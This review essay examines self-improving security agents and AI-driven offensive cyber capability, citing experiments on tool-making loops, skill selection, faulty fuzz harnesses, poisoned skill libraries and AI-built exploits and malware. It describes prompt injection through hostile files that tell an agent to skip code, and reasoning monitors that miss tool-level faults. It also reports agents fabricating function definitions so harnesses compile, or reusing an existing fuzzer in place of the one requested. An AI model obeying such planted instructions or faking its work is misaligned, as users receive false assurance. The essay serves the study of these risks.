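The bigger problem is that Mako's tools were developed on the same 104 applications used to score it. Mako had no access to source code while attacking, but the tool-making process could use it outside those runs. Narisetty and Kore concede that some tools contain knowledge specific to one application, and they leave unseen applications to future work. They also don't claim that the loop wrote every tool unattended, although elsewhere they describe it as working without manual intervention.

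Because the score comes from the company that sells the system, and LaunchSafe withholds the code and tools, outsiders can't check how general the tools are. The flags make it hard to doubt that the attacks worked, but they don't help with this question. (About 42 of the applications also needed repairs to their build or network settings before they would run on the team's computers. Narisetty and Kore say that these left the vulnerabilities and flags unchanged.)

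A perfect score is also less distinctive than it sounds. In the paper's own comparison, an agent called BoxPwnr solved 101 of the 104 challenges without source code, and a team of five people solved 91 between them. With scores this close to the maximum, the suite is a weak test of the value of self-written tools.

Some evidence points towards the model instead. Fan and colleagues cite OpenAI's own report that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench. CyberEvolver, using weaker models, scored at most 37.5% without a description of the vulnerability. The scores are hard to compare because OpenAI used only 34 of the 40 tasks and an older version of the benchmark, with graders that could be very generous.

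### Can a larger library make an agent worse?

Narisetty and Kore also offer a proof that Mako never gets worse. Let $C(T)$ be the share of targets that the agent can solve with the tool set $T$. Mako only adds tools and, in the proof, prefers existing tools when there is a tie, so

$$C(T(t+1)) \ge C(T(t)).$$

The proof assumes that adding a tool never makes the agent worse at choosing among the old ones. Narisetty and Kore state this assumption and call the result an idealisation. The proof also counts a target as solvable if any successful run exists, however unlikely. Suppose extra tools reduce $p$ for some target from 0.2 to 0.05. The target is still solvable, so $C$ doesn't change, but the expected number of turns rises from 5 to 20 and the chance of success within 25 turns falls from 99.6% to 72%.

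Their further claim that coverage must eventually reach 100% of a finite suite doesn't follow. Coverage that never falls and can't exceed 100% must level off, but it could level off at 90% if the agent never manages to write the remaining tools. The proof doesn't explain the experimental score of 104 out of 104.

Narisetty and Kore's advice on which tools to write first has a similar weakness. If each new tool adds less coverage as the library grows, always choosing the tool that adds the most gives at least 63% ($1 - 1/e$) of the best possible coverage for the same number of tools. They treat this as a rough guide. The guarantee fails when an attack needs two tools together, because the second tool is then worth more once the agent has the first.

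Experiments with skills suggest that the assumption about tool choice is often false. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) gave three open-weight models 82 tasks and the skills needed to complete them, then added irrelevant skills to the list.

| Irrelevant skills added | Relevant skills opened | Tasks solved within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 51.6% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 49.4% |
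| 1,000 | 27.4% | 38.6% |

The agents increasingly opened no skills, but seldom opened a wrong one. They often solved the task without a skill, so much of the decline in skill use didn't show up in the success rate. The length of the list wasn't the main cause. When Liu and colleagues replaced the irrelevant entries with placeholders of similar length on ten of the tasks, the share of relevant skills opened rose from 18.6% to 63.9%. By contrast, *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) identifies confusion between similar skills as the main reason selection gets worse.

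Mako's tools are programs with fully described inputs, so these numbers may not apply to them. Its fallbacks inside broader tools may also be a good defence, since they add abilities without adding more tools to choose from. Liu and colleagues found that a separate selection step also helps. When they asked the models only to choose skills from the list of 1,000, the models picked 73.9% of the relevant ones.

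### A test on unseen targets

A convincing test of Mako would freeze the library and then use applications that other people had written later. Each target would need many runs under at least four conditions:

- **No self-written tools:** the agent has only a shell and standard security programs.
- **Frozen library:** the agent can use its self-written tools but can't save new ones.
- **Active loop:** the agent can also turn failures on the new targets into tools, and the cost of doing so counts towards its budget.
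- **Stronger model:** a better model attacks with only a shell and standard programs.

If the frozen library beat the first condition, the tools would have some general value. If only the active loop beat it, Mako would be good at making tools that fit one target, and there would be little reason to keep them. If the stronger model did as well as the frozen library, it would be hard to argue that reasoning isn't scarce.

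CyberEvolver hasn't been tested this way either. It never carries skills from one target to another, and Fan and colleagues say existing benchmarks group their tasks too coarsely to study such transfer.

### Written playbooks instead of code

One self-improving security agent has been tested this way, but it saves written instructions rather than tools. In *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing*, Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026) describe EvoHunt, which develops a playbook for finding vulnerabilities in source code while keeping the model and scaffold the same. The playbook specifies where the agent should look first, how to check a suspicion and what evidence to demand.

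EvoHunt started with an empty playbook and 813 public vulnerability reports from 2023 to 2025. In each round, an agent audited a batch of projects, an evaluator compared its findings with the known vulnerabilities, and a third agent revised the playbook. EvoHunt then tested the old and new versions on the next batch and kept the better one. Developing two playbooks, one with GPT-5.4 and one with GLM-5.1, cost about \$1,400.

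Wang and colleagues then froze both playbooks and tested them on 371 vulnerabilities that became public between January and April 2026.

| Model | Playbook | Known vulnerabilities found | Found with a working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Its own | 23 | 23 |
| GLM-5.1 | None | 36 | 18 |
| GLM-5.1 | Its own | 42 | 31 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 9 | 8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | From GLM-5.1 | 24 | 15 |

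The success rates are low, partly because an agent got no credit for finding a different vulnerability in the same project. GPT-5.4's improvement is still large. The Qwen result is good evidence that one model can use a procedure that another has developed, although Qwen also received a short supplement to help it follow the playbook. GPT-5.4's reports also became more reliable. Reviewers judged 5 of 17 sampled findings false without the playbook and none of 25 with it. For GLM-5.1, the rate of false findings stayed at about 45%.

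A playbook can make an agent miss vulnerabilities. In roughly 2% to 7% of cases, an agent found the vulnerability without the playbook but not with it, probably because the playbook directed its attention elsewhere. The 7% figure is presumably GLM-5.1's, because only that model found enough vulnerabilities without a playbook to lose that many. That would be about 26 vulnerabilities, so its net gain of six may be mostly chance. Each playbook also came from a single training run, and a quarter of the test projects had appeared in training, though with different vulnerabilities.

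No published experiment seems to compare written procedures with saved tools on the same targets. People can read written procedures, which also work with different models and let the agent adapt each step. A saved tool takes less compute to use and doesn't depend on the model remembering every step. In Han and colleagues' tests, even agents that had opened the right skill, or written procedure, earned at most 64% of the marks for following its steps. With security and compliance skills, agents were worse at respecting prohibitions than at carrying out instructions, so a line in a playbook telling an agent to leave a system alone is a weak safeguard.

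## Faults in the tools that agents write

A saved tool repeats its steps exactly, including any mistakes in them. Three different faults can make such a tool dangerous in security work.

| Fault | Example | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The tool gives wrong answers | A harness never calls the function it is meant to test | The agent reports no vulnerabilities, and nobody looks further |
| The tool is insecure | An unpacking script accepts any file path it finds in an archive | A hostile archive can overwrite files on the analyst's machine |
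| The tool is sound but doesn't fit the task | A parser for an old file format reads files in a newer one | The agent misreads the data and misses or misjudges a fault |

### How a wrong tool passes its task

A tool's first test can miss a mistake, as with the "HI!" script that swapped width and height. Another script might read the width as a signed byte, which can hold values from −128 to 127. It would report the correct width for every picture up to 127 pixels wide, but would report a 200-pixel width as −56.

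In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) tried to measure how common such faults are. Their benchmark, EvolveTool-Bench, gives an agent 11 related tasks in a row. Some require an ability that the agent's tools lack, and later ones let it reuse tools it has written. The team then ran each saved tool on inputs the agent had never seen, typically about 11 per tool, to check whether it worked as intended.

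| How the agent made tools | Tools kept | Tools with no correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, without checking | 119 | 119 |
| Diagnosing and rewriting | 19 | 19 |
| Deciding whether to make a tool, then writing it | 84 | 77 |
| Total | 222 | 215 |

Hand-written tools passed every test in all 16 sets, which shows that the tests could be passed. One of the agent's tools, a record validator, also passed every test in all three runs. The agent's tools often failed silently. On deliberately awkward inputs, they ran without crashing about half the time.

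Kaliyev and Maryanskyy explain that the benchmark checks only the answer to the current task, which a tool written to fit that one input can get right. This is plausible, but the agents passed only about a third of their tasks, about the same as an agent that made no tools, so they may have solved some of those tasks without much help from the tools.

A tool that scores zero may not always compute the wrong thing. It could also fail every test because it does only part of the job or returns the right values in a different layout. In a separate trial with a Sonnet model, one tool that scored zero computed HMAC-SHA256, a standard code for authenticating messages. Python's built-in library handles most of that computation, so the tool may simply not have matched what the tests expected.

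The main experiment also used only one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In the Sonnet trial, the agent scored 95% on one session's tasks with a decoder that failed on all 12 unseen inputs, but some of Sonnet's other tools passed half of their tests. The 97% failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how current frontier models would perform. It is better evidence that an agent's success on a task is a poor indicator of whether the tool it leaves behind works.

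### A fuzzer that tests nothing

This fault is especially dangerous in a fuzzer because even a working fuzzer often finds nothing. A broken fuzzer can run all night on vulnerable code without reporting a crash, just as a working one can on sound code.

A fuzzer for the toy image parser could fail this way for several reasons:

- The harness has a faulty size check and discards every file before it reaches the parser.
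- The input generator computes the checksum over the wrong bytes, so the parser rejects every file.
- The model has written a substitute for the parser, and the fuzzer tests the substitute.
- The agent has compiled the parser without AddressSanitizer, so many memory errors cause no visible failure.

A coverage report on the parser would reveal the faulty size check and the bad checksum, because it would show that the decoder never ran, but it would not reveal the missing oracle.

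Models do write code like the substitute parser. In *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied systems that write harnesses for functions in open-source C projects. When a harness wouldn't compile because a definition was missing, the model sometimes invented the definition. More than 10 of 56 harnesses contained such fabrications.

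The usual checks on a new harness can miss a fake target function. They test whether the harness calls the target, runs for 30 to 60 seconds without crashing, and increases coverage. A harness with a fake target calls a function with the right name, the fake is probably too simple to crash, and its own branches may add to the coverage count. The team had to add a separate check for invented definitions in the harness's code.

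Sherpa, a system that lets an agent manage the whole process, produced only nine successful harnesses when tested on 85 functions. This was partly because the agent often reused a project's existing fuzzer instead of writing a new one. Such a fuzzer may work well, but it doesn't test the function the user asked about.

Harnesses written by people have faults too. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 586 harnesses already in use in OSS-Fuzz, across 70 projects. The audit found 53 faults, of which maintainers confirmed 45. Repairing the harnesses exposed two bugs in the libraries themselves. One was a memory error in OpenSSL's code for DES, an old cipher. A faulty harness had hidden this error, which was more than 25 years old.

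A bad harness can also cause false alarms, as Orion's harnesses did when they skipped a library's setup calls. Sheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to 94% of crash reports were false. Their system tries to catch harness faults before fuzzing starts. An agent reads its new harness, picks the mistakes the harness seems most likely to contain, and writes inputs to expose them. These and similar checks stopped 58 crashes that came from harnesses rather than libraries. The team contacted the maintainers of 50 projects, and those who replied worried most about having to deal with more false reports.

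False alarms waste a maintainer's time, but at least they lead someone to examine the harness. An empty result usually doesn't. How reassuring it should be depends on how likely the fuzzer is to work. Let $q$ be the probability that the code contains a bug of the kind the fuzzer is looking for, $w$ the probability that the fuzzer works, and $d$ the probability that a working fuzzer finds the bug in the time available. If a broken fuzzer never reports anything, then

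$$P(\text{bug} \mid \text{no crash}) = \frac{q(1 - wd)}{1 - qwd}.$$

Here are the results for $q = 0.5$ and $d = 0.8$, both invented numbers:

| Probability that the fuzzer works | Probability of a bug after an empty result |
|---|---|
| 100% | 17% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 0% | 50% |

Running the fuzzer for longer increases $d$ but not $w$. If the fuzzer has a one in five chance of being broken, the probability of a bug never falls below 17%. A better use of the time is to put a known bug into the parser and see whether the fuzzer finds it. This tests the harness, the generator and the oracle together, although finding one easy bug doesn't show that the fuzzer can reach the rest of the code.

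### Tools that are themselves insecure

A tool can give correct answers and still be unsafe to run. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 25 pairs of tasks, each pair based on a different type of vulnerability. The first task in a pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and gave the agent a chance to write and save a tool. The second was similar but riskier. For example, the new archive might contain a file name that points outside the folder, so a careless unpacking tool would overwrite something elsewhere on the machine.

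Across eight models, the agent behaved unsafely in the second task 65.5% of the time on average. The paper's introduction says "over 76%", but that appears to refer to the worst model, GPT-4o, which was unsafe in 19 of 25 cases, or exactly 76%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the fewest unsafe cases, with 14, but it was also the judge.

The failures had two causes. In 34.5% of all cases, on average, the saved tool was vulnerable. In another 31.0%, the tool was secure but the agent used it unsafely, usually by leaving out a check. Removing every vulnerability from the tools would therefore still have left nearly half of the failures.

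*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 11 newer models. The rate of unsafe tool reuse ranged from 24% for GPT-5.2 to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and averaged 43%. This average is not directly comparable with the earlier figure of 65.5%, because it counts only cases in which the agent reused its saved tool. It leaves out cases in which the agent ignored the tool and did something else unsafe.

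The team also reports a rate of zero before the agents began making tools, but this is true by definition, because an agent without a saved tool can't reuse one. A more useful comparison would be with an agent that writes a new script for the second task. The new script might have the same vulnerability, but the agent would at least know about the riskier task when writing it.

Tools written for safety can be insecure too. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system that writes small programs to check whether another agent's planned actions are safe. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o, more than 20% of the new programs contained vulnerabilities on average. The share reached 50% among the programs GPT-4o wrote for internet-connected devices.

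An automated audit and repair step reduced the share of vulnerable programs in one group from 44.78% to 8.20%. The real improvement may be smaller, because language models did both the auditing and the scoring, and both covered the same ten common types of weakness. Both could miss a vulnerability of another type.

### Tools made from other people's code

Agents can also make tools by adapting code they find online. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in eight popular open-source projects to create 371 samples, then asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious of six models refused 27 samples (7.28%), and GPT-4o refused one.

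Telling the models to assess a project's safety first raised the refusal rate from 7.28% to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.70% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models still accepted more than 110 of the malicious samples.

The later experiment on newer models found similar behaviour without a warning, with models accepting between 82% and 95% of the samples. The effect of a warning varied enormously. These are the results for four of the models:

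| Model | Unsafe tool reuse, before → after warning | Malicious code accepted, before → after warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24% → 20% | 84% → 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% → 40% | 86% → 3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% → 16% | 95% → 3% |
| Kimi K2 | 40% → 52% | 88% → 87% |

Claude and Gemini could evidently recognise most of the malicious code but rarely checked for it unless told to. Kimi K2 either couldn't recognise it or didn't act when it did. The warning did much less to prevent unsafe reuse of the agents' own tools, perhaps because an accidental flaw is harder to spot than deliberately malicious code. With only 25 tasks, Kimi's rise from 40% to 52% amounts to only three cases. A model that refused everything would get a perfect refusal score, so a useful test would also include clean projects.

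### Sound tools in the wrong place

A tool that is correct and secure for one job can be wrong for another. In an example from Shao and colleagues, an agent wrote a tool to remove a fixed list of personal details, including names and phone numbers, from customer data. The agent later used the same tool on medical records. The tool removed everything on its list but left ages and postal codes, which together can be enough to identify a patient.

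In security work, a tool that checks whether a web page safely displays text from users may be useless for checking how a program handles file names, even if both jobs sound like "input validation" in a tool's description. An agent that uses the wrong tool may then take a pass as evidence that the code is safe.

The program under test can also change while the tool stays the same. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2025) found that about 5% of harnesses in OSS-Fuzz lose more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update, and that the share grows over longer periods. An agent that reuses a saved harness a year later may therefore test less of the program than it did the first time, without any error message.

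Old tools tend to stay available. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes tool libraries as a ratchet, because agents add abilities but never give them up. Mako's library also only grew. If tools are never removed, one that no longer fits remains a candidate whenever an agent searches for a similar one.

The best evidence on newer models comes from tests of personal assistants rather than security agents. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT 5.6 Luna, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5. The agents first worked on ordinary tasks and could save changes to themselves. The team then froze them and gave them later tasks, such as sharing information with someone who should see only part of it. One agent had written a tool that showed sensitive details unless the caller asked it to hide them.

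Agents that could change their tools and written skills behaved unsafely in 134 of 240 later tests, while matched agents that couldn't change themselves had no failures. The researchers had searched for tests that the changed agent would fail and the unchanged one would pass, so this contrast is much too strong to take at face value. Across all the candidate tests, including those for agents that changed their memory or general instructions, the failure rate was 32% for changed agents and 24% for unchanged ones. That gap is statistically significant, but the candidates also came from a search for failures, so neither rate measures how often agents fail in ordinary use.

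The changes didn't always make the agents more capable, either. Kimi K2.5's completion rate on the later tasks was 12.5 percentage points lower when it could change its tools and skills, because the new versions were too specific to the original tasks.

Faults in tools may also be harder to notice than faults in a model's plans. Das and colleagues built a monitor that read Kimi K2.5's reasoning and tried to stop unsafe outputs. It caught about 90% of unsafe outputs from agents that had changed their memory or instructions, but only 54.8% from agents that had changed their tools or skills. The model's reasoning can look harmless if the problem is in the code it calls. The sample was small, with 79 unsafe outputs in all.

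### When the files under analysis are hostile

Security analysts often have to open files that may be malicious, whereas most programmers can assume that theirs are at worst damaged. An analyst may be examining a suspicious attachment, a piece of malware or a project that an attacker controls, and whoever made the file may have expected someone to analyse it and prepared for that.

An attacker can exploit faults in the tool itself. Suppose an agent writes a parser for a strange file format found in a malware sample and tests it on only a few examples. If the parser is in C, a false length field might cause it to write past the end of an array. Python prevents most errors of that kind, but a Python script can still run out of memory because of a false length, write to a file path taken from the sample, or pass part of the sample to the shell as a command. The archive task in *Your Agent May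 Misevolve* is a published example of this general problem.

Established analysis tools have the same weakness. Radare2, whose maintainer received 372 vulnerability reports in one email, also opens files that may be hostile. But its faults can be found and fixed once for all its users, while an agent's new parser has only one user and possibly no reviewer. An attacker would find it hard to prepare for a parser that doesn't exist yet, which offers some protection, but models may well repeat the same few mistakes. No published study seems to have measured how often hostile samples defeat parsers that agents write.

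An attacker can also put instructions for the agent in the file. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that web pages, code repositories, tickets, emails and PDFs can all carry such instructions. Even a parser with no faults can pass them to the model, because the scaffold puts the text that the parser prints into the model's next input, alongside the user's request. The model may then follow the attacker's instructions as if they came from the user.

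In security analysis, the attacker might only want the agent to overlook some of the code. They could write in a source code comment that a function has already passed review, or that automated tools should skip a folder. If the agent complies, it produces the same clean report as a fuzzer that tests nothing, and a reader would have no reason to suspect either report.

Liu and colleagues built 30 web pages with planted instructions that people wouldn't see but an agent could read. The instructions worked in 1 to 16 of the 30 cases, depending on the model. The four models they tested were not the strongest available, and reading web pages is different from examining malware, so these numbers give only a rough idea of the risk to a security agent.

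An attack's effects can last longer if the agent saves what it has learned. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a mix of nine malicious and nine harmless tasks and let them save written skills as they worked. It then erased everything except the skill library and set three more harmless tasks. The experiment covered 21 combinations of agent and skill-saving method, all using the model MiniMax-M2.7.

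Every combination saved at least one unsafe skill, and 15 of them later caused harm in the final tasks. In one example, a user asked the agent to write a script that sent private configuration files to an outside address and to save it as the standard way to set up a project. A later request for an ordinary setup caused the same leak. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the final tasks fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

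In a closer look at two combinations, the rate of harm rose from 16.0% with no malicious tasks to 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine, so most of the increase came from the first three.

These were written procedures, and the malicious requests came directly from the user. For an attack through a hostile file to succeed, the agent would first have to follow the file's instructions and then add something unsafe to the library. No published experiment seems to have tested that whole sequence on a security agent.

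## How self-written tools change the risk of offensive use

A faulty tool mostly harms the person whose agent wrote it, but a working tool can harm other people if the agent belongs to an attacker. It is hard to tell how much self-written tools add to that danger, because models improved greatly in 2026 and attackers also gained ready-made agent software.

### What a test of one configuration misses

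AI companies test how well their models can hack, usually with a fixed scaffold, fixed tools and a limited number of attempts. An agent with a shell isn't limited to its listed tools. An attacker can also change the rest of the setup after a failure, as CyberEvolver does automatically.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured what an attacker could gain from such changes on a small budget and without outside help. The agent, which used the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, solved an average of 58% of 36 test problems from a hacking contest for high school students in a single attempt of up to 20 rounds. The team then improved the agent in five ways, which they call degrees of freedom, and compared the results at a budget of eight hours on one H100 chip, or less than \$36.

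| What the attacker changes | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Run the same agent again until it gets the flag | Significant gains that shrink with each extra attempt |
| Length of an attempt | Allow more rounds of action and feedback | Significant gains, though the agent often gets stuck repeating one command |
| Prompt | After each failure, have the model revise the prompt for the next attempt | The largest gain |
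| Model weights | Retrain the model on 33 of the agent's own successful runs | Better results on new problems, but too much training makes its attempts too similar |
| Workflow | Have the model propose new scaffolds and score them on practice problems | Better than the original scaffold, with erratic progress |

The best result was more than 40% above the baseline in relative terms, which means that at least 81% of the 36 problems were solved, about eight more than at baseline.

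Part of that gain comes simply from trying more often. The team ran each task $k_0$ times, counted the $c$ successes, and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts would succeed as

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{k_0 - c}{k} \Big/ \binom{k_0}{k}.$$

If an agent solves a task in three of 12 runs, for example, its chance of success is 25% with one attempt and 84% with five. The 58% baseline is for one attempt, while the best result is for several. Revising the prompt beat plain repetition, so the revisions also helped.

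Repetition works only if the attacker can start afresh each time. An attacker can do this with a program on their own computer, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues call targets like the login page *stateful* and allow only one attempt on them. An attacker can still improve the agent on practice targets beforehand, but this takes more computing, and the gains within the computing budget were smaller.

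Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators at least increase the number and length of attempts until the score stops improving. None of the seven earlier evaluations they list, which include reports by OpenAI and Anthropic, tested revised prompts, retraining or new workflows.

The experiment used a model that is weak by current standards, and it did not test tool-writing separately. It is good evidence that testing an agent in a fixed configuration understates its risk, but weaker evidence about self-written tools.

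A test can also understate risk if it counts only attacks that use the expected route. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 patched vulnerabilities in open-source projects, Chrome's V8 engine and the Linux kernel. In each task, the agent receives a particular vulnerability and must write an exploit that captures a flag. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 36 flags, but only 15 of them through the intended vulnerability. Mythos Preview captured 226, 157 of them through the intended one. Counting only the intended route would have missed more than half of Opus 4.6's successful attacks.

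### Code without a known signature

Antivirus programs compare files with a database of *signatures*, which are patterns, such as sequences of bytes, that identify known pieces of malicious code. This works well when an attacker uses the same program on thousands of machines, because a report from one victim can protect the rest, but badly if a model writes a different program each time.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes five malware families with AI features. In three of them, a model produced code or commands while the malware was running:

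| Malware | What the model produced | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | New versions of the malware's own code | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Scripts for ransomware | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Commands that collected documents and system information | In use against real targets |

PROMPTFLUX is the clearest attempt to avoid signature-based detection. One version prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the entire program every hour. But the malware was unfinished and could not yet compromise a victim's machine or network.

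APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used the PROMPTSTEAL malware against Ukraine. This was the first time Google had observed malware querying a language model in a live operation. PROMPTSTEAL used the same model that Wei and colleagues tested. It ran the model's commands and sent the output to the attacker, apparently without returning it to the model, so it was not an agent in the sense used here.

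Both programs still had weaknesses that defenders could use. They contained fixed prompts, which can serve as signatures, and they depended on an outside service. Google disabled the accounts and other resources connected with PROMPTFLUX. New code also doesn't change what an attack does, so software that monitors behaviour can still flag a program that copies private documents to an unfamiliar server. No one seems to have published a figure for how much more often freshly generated malware escapes detection.

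### Attacks without a human operator

By November 2026, Google was reporting much more capable systems. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from simple prompts to autonomous multi-agent systems. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes the main example, exploit_agent. The system compared popular web software before and after each security patch, looked for the flaw the patch had fixed, then wrote an exploit and ran it, without needing human approval for any step. Only two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen a fully autonomous attack system in real use.

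The system and data from victims were on an exposed server. According to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, the data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Neither Otto nor Riley reports how many victims the system compromised with exploits it wrote itself. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords, so some break-ins may not have needed a new exploit.

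The early evidence on detection is mixed. Code written for one target is unlikely to match an existing signature, but agents that run without restrictions leave many traces, which for now makes them easier to detect. Many of their exploits also don't work. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the 21 October release of patches for two vulnerabilities in the programming language PHP. Otto reports that most were nonfunctional and probably AI-generated.

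Criminals had a similar problem in May, when mistakes in implementing an AI-built exploit probably interfered with their plan to use it on a large scale. The exploit got around two-factor authentication in a web administration tool, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's makers don't yet know about.

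### The adaptive worm experiment

A computer worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to another. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of exploits, so defenders could stop them by patching a few vulnerabilities. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) tested a worm that used an AI agent to work out an attack for each machine. In 15 week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, it gained high-level access to 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4.

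The paper gives these results as 73.8% and 61.8% of the network. The second figure is right, but the first should be 70% (23.1 out of 33). The 73.8% seems to come from dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the average number of vulnerabilities the worm identified.

The researchers had planted known vulnerabilities in the machines, so a well-maintained network would presumably be much harder to attack. They also deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, so the experiment provides no evidence that such a worm would escape detection. It does show that patching one or two vulnerabilities may no longer be enough to stop a worm. An AI company couldn't have stopped this one by closing an account, because the worm didn't use a commercial AI service.

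### Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits

Writing an exploit for a known vulnerability used to require scarce expertise. In early 2026, Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try to exploit vulnerabilities it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, and the model succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced working exploits 181 times and gained partial control 29 more times.

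The figure of 181 is the number of successful attempts, many of which presumably exploited the same vulnerabilities. The test environment also left out the browser's process sandbox and some other defences, so these exploits would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's computer. The improvement over Opus 4.6 is still very large.

Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious vulnerabilities overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. But they had colleagues who specialised in this work, so a criminal without such help might find it harder.

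### From patch to exploit in hours

A patch protects the users who install it, but attackers can also study it to find the vulnerability it fixes. An *N-day* is a publicly known vulnerability that some users haven't yet patched. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly Anthropic's models could get from a patch to an exploit. The tests used 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system.

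For Firefox, the models received the changed source code, a severity rating and runnable copies of the JavaScript engine before and after the patch. For Windows, which is closed-source, they worked from compiled programs and approximate reconstructions of the code. Each model had three attempts per vulnerability. A Firefox exploit counted as a success if it read a secret that the engine should not be able to reach. On Windows, the exploit had to give an ordinary user full control of the system.

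| | Firefox engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities tested | 18 | 21 |
| Proofs of concept by Mythos Preview | 14 | 18 |
| Time to its first proof of concept | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Working exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Working exploits by Opus 4.8, a publicly available model | 2 | 0 |

The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour and all eight took roughly 12 hours. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* reports that the slowest Windows exploit took about 5.7 hours. By comparison, Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took attackers at least a month to exploit.

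The Windows exploits cost \$15,700 in model usage, or about \$2,000 each. Mythos Preview also produced proofs of concept for 13 of the 14 Windows vulnerabilities that Microsoft had rated as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. It turned one of the vulnerabilities rated unlikely into a full exploit.

These times are the fastest of three attempts, and the Windows times leave out about two hours spent preparing the reconstructed code. The Firefox tests used only the browser's JavaScript engine, and the Windows exploits work only for an attacker who can already run programs on the machine. A real attack also requires finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. The paper concludes that a lone operator could turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. This slightly overstates its results, since 13 of the 21 Windows patches led to no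 exploit and the other eight cost \$15,700.

Anthropic ran these tests with its safeguards switched off and published them in June. Newer models are now available, so the best current times are probably shorter. The evidence from real attacks in the second half of 2026 fits this picture:

- Attackers exploited two vulnerabilities in PaperCut's print management software as zero-days in late August. Riley reports that security researchers then used language models to write working exploits within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably also used AI-written exploits began and went on to hit hundreds of organisations.
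- ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a campaign to steal login details in which agents did the planning, building and execution. It took less than six hours.
- Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers had exploited in August, according to Otto, compared with 11 a month earlier in the year and an average of eight in 2025.

The last figure is weak evidence about AI because it covers only detected attacks from a single month. A broader analysis, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), does conclude that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

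Further increases in speed may matter less than the change that has already happened. Let $E$ be the time between a patch and a working exploit, and $D$ the time until a particular machine installs the patch. The exploit can then threaten that machine for $\max(0, D - E)$. Xiao and colleagues use Microsoft's Windows Autopatch service as an example of fairly fast patching, and it forces a restart on day 11. With $D = 11$ days:

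| Time to exploit ($E$) | Time the machine is exposed |
|---|---|
| 30 days | None |
| 7 days | 4 days |
| 1 day | 10 days |
| 6 hours | 10.75 days |

Cutting $E$, the time it takes to produce an exploit, from a month to a day exposes this machine for ten days, and cutting it further to six hours adds only 18 hours. Once exploits take less than a day, exposure depends almost entirely on how long people take to install patches.

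### Tool-making, stronger models or ready-made software

The Mythos Preview results are mostly evidence of a stronger model. Xiao and colleagues gave every model they tested a shell, a text editor and the same analysis programs. Carlini and colleagues say they didn't train Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

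An exploit is itself a program that the agent writes during the task, so a model that couldn't write and run code would have scored zero. But tool-making doesn't explain why Mythos Preview did so much better than Opus 4.8, which could also write code.

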